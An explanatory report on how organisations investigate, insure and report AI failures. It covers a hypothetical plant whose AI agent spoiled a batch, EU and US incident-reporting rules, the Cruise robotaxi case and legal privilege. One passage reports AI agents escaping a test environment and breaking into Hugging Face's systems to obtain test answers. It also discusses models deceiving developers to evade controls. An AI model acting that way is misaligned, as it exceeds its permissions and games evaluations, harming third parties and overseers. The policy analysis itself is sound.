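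Most of the insurers in RAND's analysis neither exclude AI nor promise to cover it, which the industry calls "silent" cover. The plant's property policy may well be silent too. That could help the plant, because a policy that covers all accidental damage doesn't usually require the customer to show that a human caused the damage. RAND concluded that silent policies can still provide cover but make disputes more likely.

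A few insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Hinton lists Munich Re, which insures against underperforming models and false output, and specialists such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). British insurers seem more willing than American ones to write AI into ordinary policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

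Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They coded each pair as covered, silent, excluded or not publicly addressed. They counted a danger such as hallucination as covered if a product page named it, and they acknowledge that this gives an upper limit on coverage, because marketing and contract wording can differ. A buyer at the plant should check the contract's wording against the night's events. Munich Re's longest-standing AI product insures against drift, the decline of a model's performance over time. That cover might not pay for an agent that would have raised the setting in 3% of cases from its first day.

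Some dedicated cover comes with a standard. Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that AIUC both certifies and insures AI agents. Its standard, AIUC-1, includes requirements for logging an agent's activity and planning how to handle failures. A plant that met those two requirements would find a root-cause review much easier. But a certificate applies to the agent as tested, and no general test would reveal that this plant never withdraws its old maintenance notes.

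### What insurers know about AI losses

In November 2026 Allianz Commercial, the corporate business of the German insurer Allianz, said that AI would not rank among the 20 largest causes of loss in its current claims data, although businesses in its annual survey had ranked AI as their second-largest risk. In a press release reprinted in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), the company attributes part of this gap to record-keeping. Many losses involving AI are recorded under established headings such as cyber, product liability or directors' and officers' liability. Others are missed because nobody can establish that AI played a part.

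An analyst searching the insurer's records two years later for losses caused by AI agents would probably miss the plant's claim too, because a clerk who reads "a batch overheated" on the proof of loss will file it under damaged stock.

Allianz has proposed grouping AI-related losses under four headings: losses that AI causes directly; losses in which it is a material factor in a wider problem, such as a lawsuit over exaggerated claims about AI; losses from crimes and attacks that it makes easier; and losses that last longer because a business depends on it. The plant's batch belongs under the first. Some of its downtime might belong under the last if the night shift had forgotten how to run the reactor by hand. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Allianz is building a way to track claims by cause across all its types of policy, and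 that most insurers are not yet set up to do this.

Allianz has a commercial interest in persuading customers that the danger is larger than the claims suggest. Its explanation is plausible, but hidden losses are hard to count, and the company gives no estimate of how many there are. The cost of its example cases, which include a truck crash and a shareholder lawsuit, is also uncertain. The press release gives a total cost to insurers of around $100 million, while Hinton reports that figure for each case.

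RAND's report used public data instead of insurance claims. Sellers (2026) presented the report's figures to insurance brokers in October, in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*. The report covered 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, all involving generative AI. Misinformation and deepfakes accounted for 599 of the incidents (84%), while 150 of the lawsuits (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Sellers writes that companies that merely use AI "barely register in the data yet".

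An underwriter pricing the plant's insurance can learn very little from 599 deepfakes and 150 disputes over training. The shortage of factory cases doesn't show that agents in factories are safe. Newspapers report fake videos of politicians and people sue over copied books, but a plant that ruins its own batch has nobody to sue and good reason not to publicize the loss.

Underwriters have partly filled the gap with opinion. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at the London insurance market, asked its members to rate possible AI losses, including downtime from an AI malfunction. These ratings may help insurers decide where to look, but insurers can't get a failure rate from them. Rosanes describes a study by AIUC, which sells an alternative to conventional policies. The study found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may lie in conventional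 policies not written with agents in mind.

### Whether insurance encourages companies to learn

Insurers have improved safety before. From the 1860s, the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured, and owners had to accept the inspections to get cover. Supporters of AI insurance hope for something similar. An insurer could charge less for a well-controlled agent and refuse cover to a plant without activity logs. It could also compare failures across hundreds of customers, while each customer sees only its own. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, treats a working market as essential to governing AI. Trout, now a research fellow at AIUC, completed the research before joining.

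The legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expect worries about insuring AI liability to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that cyber insurance also began with small amounts of explicit cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. The comparison is good evidence that insurers will sell AI cover without a long loss history. But the size of the cyber market is weak evidence about whether their customers will have fewer failures.

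Pricing is the weakest of the three mechanisms for now. Suppose 2% of plants with such agents have a claim each year, and a rule requiring human approval of unusual settings would halve that. An insurer would need roughly 2,300 plant-years with the rule, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from claims alone. That would take 23 years with 100 plants in each group, and the plants would have replaced their agents many times by then. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, also says that companies which use generative AI heavily, or have already had serious incidents, tend to be more interested in cover. If insurers can't tell those customers apart from safer ones, they will either charge the safer ones too much or lose money.

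Required controls depend much less on claims data. An engineer can see that a hard limit on the reactor's temperature would have saved the batch, even if the insurer has no similar claims. Insurers could already require such limits, preserved logs and a tested way of running the plant by hand as conditions of cover. They could also ask for replay results, since an underwriter would learn more about this agent from 3,000 replays than from decades of claims at other plants. The terms of cover would have to depend on the evidence, because an insurer that only checks a box for "human oversight" would have approved the plant's oversight even though its night operator was overstretched.

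An insurer that excludes AI failures has little reason to study them, and one whose policy doesn't mention AI has little reason to ask about agents until a claim arrives. Even an insurer that pays has limited interest in a root-cause review. It needs the total loss, the dates and perhaps a case against the provider, and it can protect itself after a bad year by raising the premium or adding an exclusion.

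The plant still has reason to investigate, because its deductible and waiting period leave it to bear €340,000 of the loss. But its findings could be pooled with others only if its insurer recorded more than "a batch overheated". Two extra lines on the proof of loss, one for the AI system and its version and one for the action it took, would let an analyst find the claim later and compare it with others.

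## What regulators require to be reported

An insurer can settle a claim on a single sentence about the cause. Some regulators accept about as little, but others require a root-cause analysis, so a filed report is not always less thorough than a root-cause review. Most regulators require the first report before anyone knows why the system failed.

Four questions determine what an organisation has to file:

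1. Which laws apply to it? This depends on its role and its sector. A deployer with no duty to report under AI law may still have one under cybersecurity law.
2. Does the event meet the trigger? Some laws count only harm that has happened, while others include events that could have caused it.
3. When did the organisation become aware of the event? Most deadlines run from that moment.
4. What must it say about the cause, in the first report and in the last?

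act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, describes the EU code of practice for general-purpose models, which applies to the most capable models ("models with systemic risk"). Sidhu and colleagues compare the EU's AI Act with the laws of California and New York. The table adds the rules for automated vehicles and two EU cybersecurity laws: NIS2, which covers many essential industries, and DORA, which covers finance.

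| Regime | Trigger | Who reports to whom | First deadline | Final report | Causal analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Provider of a high-risk system to a national authority, or sometimes the EU's AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | A complete report, with no fixed date | An investigation with a risk assessment and corrective action |
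| EU code of practice | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Provider of the model to the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Within 60 days of resolution, with updates every 4 weeks until then | Root-cause analysis |
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | Developer of a frontier (most advanced) model to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | None | None |
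| New York, RAISE Act | Same definition as California | Frontier developer to the state | 72 hours | None | None |
| US crash-reporting order (June 2025 version) | Crash with automated driving in use at impact or just before | Manufacturer or operator to the road safety agency, NHTSA | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for many minor ones | No separate final report | None, only a description of the crash |
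| NIS2 | Significant incident affecting network and information systems | Company in a covered sector to the national cybersecurity authority | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notification | One month after the notification | Likely root cause or type of threat |
| DORA | Major incident affecting information technology | Financial company to its supervisor | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of awareness | One month after the interim report | Root-cause analysis |

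### What is in force in December 2026

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the duty to report probably begins in practice only when the rules on high-risk systems take effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, postponed those rules to December 2027 or August 2028. A provider whose system kills someone before then would be wise to report anyway, because under the formal reading it could be liable for not reporting.

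Even after those dates, many older systems will be exempt. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If one unit is sold before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. An agent may soon lose the exemption if its provider keeps replacing the underlying model, but the Omnibus does not specify how large a change must be to count as significant.

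The guidance on Article 73 is also unfinished. The Act required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025), but the Commission appears not to have published one by early December. Providers can use the draft to prepare, though its details may still change.

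Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have to report serious incidents under Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Formal enforcement begins on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The code of practice is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. The Commission published a separate reporting template for these models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

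California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027. DORA has applied since January 2025. NIS2 works through national laws, which several countries passed late, so a company has to check the version in its own country.

### Whether the plant has to report

The plant's €780,000 loss would probably lead to an insurance claim but no report under any AI law. Article 73 requires the agent's provider to report, but only if the agent is high-risk. Chemical production is not on Annex III's list of critical infrastructure, which covers services such as water, gas and electricity. The agent could still be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, for example if the reactor counts as pressure equipment that needs an outside assessment.

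The European Union narrowed the term "safety component" in the Omnibus. A system no longer qualifies if it is used solely for purposes such as automation, performance optimisation or quality control and has no bearing on safety. It does qualify if its failure would endanger health and safety. At the plant, whether the agent qualifies depends on the limits in the control software, which protected the vessel but not the batch. The provider can argue that a bad setting costs money without endangering anyone if those limits work independently of the agent and hold whatever it does, but not if the agent can change or bypass them.

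The damage may also be too small to require a report. The Act covers "serious harm to property" but sets no minimum amount, and most of what the plant lost is profit, which is hard to describe as damaged property. The company that trained the underlying model faces the same question under the code of practice. The American laws do not apply, since they cover frontier developers and far greater harm.

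The plant is most likely to be unprepared for NIS2, which covers chemical manufacturers, generally those with 50 or more employees, and puts the reporting duty on the plant itself. An incident can be significant without an attack if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss. It is unclear whether this event was an "incident", which the law defines as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services that depend on network and information systems. The plant could argue that nothing was compromised, because its computers worked all night and the agent used an account with permission to change the setting. A lawyer could reply that a wrong temperature in the control system is a loss of integrity.

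The plant has to decide quickly whether to report. If the morning shift discovers the spoiled batch at 06:00, a warning would be due by 06:00 the next day, before the 30-hour stoppage is over. A short call to the national authority takes little effort. If the plant decides not to report, it should record its reasons and the facts it had, because new facts could change the decision. An injury or a release of fumes could also trigger workplace-safety and chemical-accident rules, whether or not an AI system was involved.

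### Reporting before the cause is known

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. For a death, suspecting a link is enough. The report is due at the latest 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the type of incident, after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, became aware of the incident.

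Showing a causal link is a much lower standard than explaining the failure. Plant staff can see from one entry in the control log that the agent changed the setting, long before a replay shows why. The draft guidance also counts indirect links. Latham & Watkins give the example of an AI system that misreads a medical test and a clinician who harms the patient by acting on the result. By the same reasoning, the night operator's failure to restore the temperature would not release the agent's provider from the duty to report.

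The draft also covers a broad range of system failures. Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* lists misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. The threshold is higher for breaches of fundamental rights, which A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes as reportable only if they interfere with those rights significantly and on a large scale, as when a credit-scoring system excludes people with names from certain regions.

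Suppose that in 2029 the provider has a new agent on the market, which the law classes as high-risk. On 1 June it overheats a reactor, and fumes put a worker in hospital. The plant informs the provider that day, and on 4 June the provider confirms from the log that the agent changed the setting. The first part of the Commission's draft template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), would look like this:

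| Field | Provider's entry | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving authority | The market surveillance authority in the plant's country | The place of the incident counts, not the provider's home country |
| Reference number | Blank | The authority assigns it, and later reports need it |
| Date of submission | 2029-06-05 | The authority can compare it with the deadline |
| Date of incident, from and to | 2029-06-01 to 2029-06-01 | A fault that went unnoticed for weeks needs a range |
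| Date and time of detection | 2029-06-01, 02:40 | This may be well after the agent's action, here at 02:10 |
| Date the manufacturer knew the incident was reportable | 2029-06-04 | "Manufacturer" here means the provider |
| Type of report | Initial | The other options include follow-up, final, and combined initial and final |

The form has separate fields for three easily confused dates: when the harm happened, when someone noticed it, and when the provider realised it had to report. A provider can't extend the deadline by being slow to realise that it must report. The provider learned of the injury on 1 June, so the latest it can report is 16 June, whatever date it enters in the third field. If the worker died, a cautious provider would count ten days from 1 June and file by 11 June.

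The provider may send an incomplete first report that describes the agent's action and the injury and states that the cause is still under investigation. It must then investigate and take corrective action, but it must not alter the system before telling the authority. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. In this example the deadline is 12 June, when the provider may not have finished its replays. The authority could therefore restrict or withdraw the agent based on an incomplete report, so the provider has good reason to include any evidence that the danger is limited to one site.

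If the same company or group developed both the model and the system built on it, the provider usually reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure. For sensitive uses that already have equivalent reporting rules, such as some of those under NIS2 and DORA, Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. They report other harms under the existing rules. A company that breaks the reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies.

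### How much regulators require about causes

The code of practice for general-purpose models has the most detailed reporting requirement among the AI rules. According to act legal's summary, the provider's first report gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the response so far, and any recommendation to the authorities. The provider can later add a root-cause analysis and any related pattern from monitoring, which can include near misses. The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed.

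If the plant's incident fell under the code, the company behind the model would have to explain it by identifying the old maintenance note as an input and saying which safeguards had failed to stop the change. The company might never learn about the day engineers who had been correcting the agent for three months, because they work for somebody else. It could also complete the item without explaining why its managers had judged the model ready for industrial use. The code calls for more detail for more severe incidents, but it does not set a number of replays or require the company to test rival explanations.

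The cybersecurity rules have a similar gap. A final report under NIS2 must give the root cause or type of threat that "is likely to have triggered the incident", which a company could do in a sentence. DORA ties the final report to a completed root-cause analysis, and its standard form sorts causes into categories such as process failure, system failure and human error, which supervisors can count across hundreds of banks. But a bank that ticks "human error" hasn't explained why the error happened, which a good review would investigate. Article 73 requires "the necessary investigations" and leaves the provider to work out what those are.

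California and New York do not require a causal analysis. A developer reporting an incident in California must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as reportable, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. An incident in July 2026 showed how little information the state might receive. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents built on two of its models, with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test.

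Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that this incident was reportable under SB 53, the RAISE Act or a similar Illinois law, which all use the same definition. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, in one case more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, that it do so outside a test designed to elicit the deception, and that the deception show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The agents may have met the first two conditions, but the increased risk is harder to establish because there were no injuries and the financial damage was limited.

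Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need to investigate before it can say whether a model was deceptive, even though reporting is meant to reveal such facts. They would lower the reporting threshold and ask for more information, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long detection took, whether similar events had happened before, and what safeguards would be in place when testing resumed. A competent root-cause review would answer nearly all of these questions. The objection is persuasive for dangerous events like this one, but combining a low threshold with a long questionnaire would be burdensome, and Arnold and Llerena accept that most events could wait for a periodic report.

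OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable in the EU but that future ones may not be. The code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which must be reported within five days, fits such a case much better than a test for deception.

Regulators can seek more information when a first report lacks detail. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. For the AI systems it supervises directly, the AI Office can also demand access and explanations, order a company to keep records, and question staff during an inspection. The quality of the causal analysis may depend more on whether officials use these powers than on the wording of a form.

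### How purpose, anonymity and enforcement shape reports

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting in nine US industries, from nuclear power and aviation to pesticides and dams. It finds that a reporting system can be designed to help people learn from failures or to hold companies accountable, but rarely does both well. Companies that expect a fine will report only what they must and word it carefully, and engineers are more likely to describe a mistake that harmed nobody if they expect protection.

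The best-known system for learning from incidents is aviation's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million voluntary reports since 1975. It is run by NASA rather than by the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The railways copied the model, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some left because they thought it ineffective. Anonymity and a neutral operator are evidently not enough to get companies to take part if they see no benefit. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener than railways, because the developers compete hard and already share little technical information.

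Mandatory reporting gets reports from companies that would not file them voluntarily. One analysis attributes 90% of the reports in a central US database of medical product problems to manufacturers with a legal duty to file. Another study found that identity-theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. The wording of the duty also matters. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Vague terms such as "serious harm to property" could similarly let AI providers avoid reporting.

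Compulsory systems mostly collect severe cases, which are a small part of what goes wrong. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They suggest using separate channels for the two purposes and letting companies report serious events in stages. But more channels mean more paperwork. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other.

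The comparison is a set of American case studies, and Wei and Heim did not calculate whether the benefits of reporting exceed its costs. Still, it gives a fair idea of what to expect from the AI laws now taking effect. Most require a named company to report severe harm to an authority with power over it, so regulators will probably receive a small number of carefully worded accounts. If the plant's night operator had restored the temperature at 02:15 and saved the batch, his account would have been useful to every other plant using the same agent, but none of the AI laws would have required anyone to report it.

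## Writing both documents when lawsuits are likely

Suppose fumes from the plant's overheated reactor had put a worker in hospital. Within a few weeks the plant would have to carry out a root-cause review, claim on its insurance and perhaps report to a regulator, while the worker's lawyer prepared a claim for damages. The three documents have different readers and different standards:

| | Root-cause review | Insurance report | Regulatory report |
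|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Managers and engineers | Claims staff and adjusters | Officials |
| Question | Why did it happen, and what must change? | Does the policy cover the loss, and for how much? | Is anyone still in danger, and did the company comply? |
| Author | Investigators who know the process but did not approve the agent's powers | Whoever manages the company's insurance, with its accountants | Compliance staff or lawyers, with an engineer |
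| Deadline | The company's own, usually some weeks | Notice at once; proof of loss often within 60 days of a request | Hours to 15 days for most first reports, then updates |
| Depth on causes | As far back as anyone can change something | Often one sentence | Anything from nothing to a root-cause analysis |
| Uncertainty | Rival explanations, with the evidence for each | Confirmed facts, no guesses | An incomplete first report, labelled as incomplete and corrected later |
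| Consequence of error | The failure happens again | The insurer refuses or reduces payment | Fines, suspension or prosecution |

The documents don't have to contain the same information. An adjuster, for example, has no use for the results of 200 replays. But a lawyer who obtains all three documents will look for contradictions between them, and for facts the company left out of a report even though it knew them when it filed.

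### What the Cruise robotaxi did

Cruise, a self-driving taxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), left out such a fact. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the light and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

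Cruise (2024) later published two investigations in a single filing. The law firm Quinn Emanuel had examined how the company dealt with the authorities, and the engineering consultancy Exponent had analysed the car's behaviour. Exponent's account survives the many redactions well enough to give a timeline, measured from the moment the robotaxi hit the woman:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits her at about 22 mph; the robotaxi is doing about 18 mph in the next lane |
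| −0.78 | She lands in front of the robotaxi |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer because something is in its way |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +1.8 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off |
| +3.8 | Traction control reacts as her body resists the car's motion |
| +5.8 | The software detects that one wheel is turning differently from the others and orders an immediate stop |
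| +8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car moved on because its software classified a frontal impact as a side impact. Just before the collision, the laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, and the software placed her beside the car. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was labelled wrongly on its map, so it kept driving to find a better place to stop.

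A camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but never recognised or tracked a person. The car finally stopped because the software treated the mismatch between its wheels as a malfunction.

Engineers could act on much of this by correcting the map or making an emergency stop the default when the point of impact is uncertain. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, proposes that after hitting a pedestrian, the car should wait for a human to confirm remotely that it may move. This repair depends less on what the software perceives.

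Exponent's analysis of the robotaxi's first impact with the woman is less convincing. It concluded that the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted when the other car hit her. But it also calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have been early enough, which would have given the robotaxi about 2.1 seconds to react after the other car hit her. Exponent had better grounds for finding that a human driver would probably have hit her too, but that doesn't show that the robotaxi couldn't have avoided her. Koopman holds that the robotaxi could have avoided the impact in several ways.

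### What Cruise left out of its reports

Cruise filed its first report with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, at 2:37 the following afternoon. The form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise wrote nothing about what the car had done after its first stop.

By then more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, because an engineer had posted the news on an internal channel at 3:45 that morning. The paralegal who drafted the report did not know. Company policy required approval from a deputy general counsel, who had discussed the dragging with colleagues before a meeting with NHTSA that morning. Reviewers changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody raised the dragging.

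The update due after ten days omitted the dragging for a simpler reason. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news of the incident, "in particular, any status on the ped?" One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning he had heard nothing about the woman's medical condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and reported that there were no updates, and no lawyer checked the report. Cruise first described the dragging in a third report on 3 November, after GM pressed it to do so.

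Staff also had chances to explain the dragging in person. In briefings on 3 October, they planned to play a 45-second video without explaining it. Bad internet connections probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody described aloud what they had probably missed. NHTSA received the full video that afternoon. California's Department of Motor Vehicles waited ten days for a copy and learned from another agency that the car had moved again.

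Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people to find out how this had happened. Executives had become fixated on correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi alone. More than 200 employees passed through a virtual "war room" with nobody in overall charge, and different people briefed different agencies. Cruise had also been slow to use its own evidence:

- The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system alerted staff only at 6:28, after it had processed the rest of the car's data.
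- A contractor had photographed a trail of blood at the scene. He was told to bring his phone in rather than post the pictures on the usual channel.
- Cruise did not interview the remote operators who had been monitoring the car until 10 October.

Koopman infers in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the remote operators knew of the dragging almost immediately. Quinn Emanuel was more cautious because it could not interview the operators itself and had only a colleague's notes of what they had said.

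Exponent's work did not cover Cruise's safety culture, and Quinn Emanuel left the safety of the cars to engineers. The two investigations therefore show why the software pulled the car over and why a paralegal wrote the report, but not who had judged the cars ready to drive without a human on board, or on what evidence. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that the law firm's clients were both Cruise and GM, and that it quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's.

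The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees had set out to mislead regulators. It argued that Cruise was unlikely to have sent the full video to one agency while hiding it from another. But in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. The finding of good faith therefore shouldn't be treated as settled, though the charge doesn't disprove it, because a company may accept such a charge to avoid a trial.

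### What the omission cost

The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, and fines followed over the next 13 months. Cruise offered to pay the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) $75,000. The CPUC questioned that amount and suggested $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had lacked the full facts. It then imposed a fine of $112,500, the maximum according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise agreed to pay a further $1.5 million in NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which also required regular reports on its operations and a plan for better reporting. While checking its older filings, the company found four more that lacked necessary details.

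The federal charge brought a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement under which prosecutors could revive the case if Cruise broke its terms. In its announcement, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office gave the company credit for publishing its investigation and sharing some privileged documents.

The fines came to about $2.1 million and were for what Cruise had failed to disclose. Cruise also reportedly paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024). Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) recounts that the company lost its chief executive, dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff. Some of these other consequences would probably have followed such a crash however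 well Cruise had reported it.

### How privilege affects an investigation

Cruise's law firm marked its report as privileged, and Cruise later waived the privilege for the report and for some messages involving its in-house lawyers. Most companies don't waive it. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, including those with experts the lawyer hires to help. Work-product protection covers documents a company prepares because it expects litigation. Neither covers the underlying facts, such as those in the plant's control log.

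An investigation usually serves both safety and legal defence, and judges must decide which purpose determines whether it is privileged. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, list what American courts consider after a cyberattack: who hired, supervised and paid the investigators, what services they provided, what they wrote and who read it. These criteria make a good review harder to keep privileged, because it looks like ordinary business if it makes recommendations and circulates among the engineers who must carry them out.

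Three American rulings on data breaches made lawyers much more nervous:

- **Capital One (2020).** The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant. After the breach, its lawyers signed an agreement for much the same work, and the bank gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. The court concluded that the bank would have needed a similar report without any lawsuit, and ordered disclosure.
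- **Clark Hill (2021).** This law firm said that one team had investigated for business purposes and another for its lawyers. The court found that only the supposedly legal investigation had produced a full report, which the firm had also shared with its IT staff and the FBI.
- **Rutter's (2021).** A witness for this chain of convenience stores testified that the investigation was meant to find out whether attackers had taken data, and that he had not been expecting lawsuits at the time.

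Lawyers dispute these decisions. Saunders (2021), in *What Makes Forensic Reports Different?*, finds them hard to reconcile with the privilege that courts often grant to other internal investigations. The problem is older than cybersecurity. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), a widow sought the railway's internal report on the collision that had killed her husband. The railway had written it to prevent accidents and to prepare its defence. Britain's highest court ordered disclosure because preparing for litigation had not been the report's dominant purpose.

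Courts in most of continental Europe order parties to exchange far fewer documents than American courts do, so the plant's risk depends partly on where someone sues. Its provider's risk is growing because of a new EU product liability directive, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software as a product and lets an injured person with a plausible claim ask a court to order the disclosure of relevant evidence.

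### Why written findings disappear

Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others involved in responding to cyberattacks. None of the 23 lawyers they interviewed always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report less than 5% of the time, because it would have to list every mistake the company had made.

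Insurers helped create this system. Many cyber policies give customers an emergency number that connects them to a law firm, which chooses the investigators and defines their work. Some of these law firms handle thousands of incidents a year, and an investigator who annoys one can lose a lot of business. Several investigators described the law firm as their real client.

When lawyers allow a report, they edit it closely. One lawyer asked for no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator spent two or three days arguing over whether he could describe a server as vulnerable. Lawyers particularly dislike written recommendations. If investigators propose nine repairs and the company makes three, an opponent can cite the other six in a lawsuit after the next attack.

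The usual alternative is to give the advice orally. Some lawyers consider this sufficient, but investigators told the researchers that it works badly for complicated repairs. One said nobody could read out 7,000 network addresses for a company to block. Staff leave, and those who remain have no document to support a request for money. Because lawyers are more willing to put flattering findings in writing, companies also keep the poorest records of the incidents they could learn the most from.

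The insurers that pay for these investigations almost never receive the written results. Lawyers usually brief them by telephone, and one broker described slide presentations that insurers could not copy or photograph. The lawyers fear that sharing a report could waive privilege, and some also worry that the insurer will deny the claim or raise the premium. Many insurers accept this because they would also have to pay if the policyholder lost a lawsuit. A few have begun to object, including a foreign insurer that refused to pay a claim until it saw the report.

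These interviews can't establish how common each practice is, and the researchers did not interview in-house lawyers. *Lessons Lost*, by Woods, Böhme and colleagues, covers the same subject using 69 interviews, data on commercial relationships and a validation workshop, but the two research teams overlap, so it is not independent confirmation. The evidence also concerns cyberattacks, where an outsider did the damage, and a company might have more to fear from a written explanation if its own AI agent was responsible.

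### Whether people would say less without privilege

Lawyers have a serious argument for secrecy. Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire* warns that an unprotected report can be "a roadmap for plaintiffs". If the plant's engineers expect the injured worker's lawyer to quote them, they may not mention that for three months they told the agent to ignore old notes. Early written theories can also be wrong. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues about a chief executive who was convinced that attackers had come in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps later showed that the intrusion had begun earlier.

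Some evidence supports this argument. Before the Capital One ruling made protection for written reports less certain, one lawyer commissioned them in about 75% of cases. Afterwards, he did without them in more than 75%.

But the lawyer made that choice, rather than frightened engineers. Lawyers also strengthen a claim to privilege by restricting who may see the findings, which can leave the people who need them uninformed. By comparison, courts rarely protect security assessments carried out before any attack. Lawyers tone these down too, but most of those interviewed thought the lack of protection seldom stopped companies from commissioning them.

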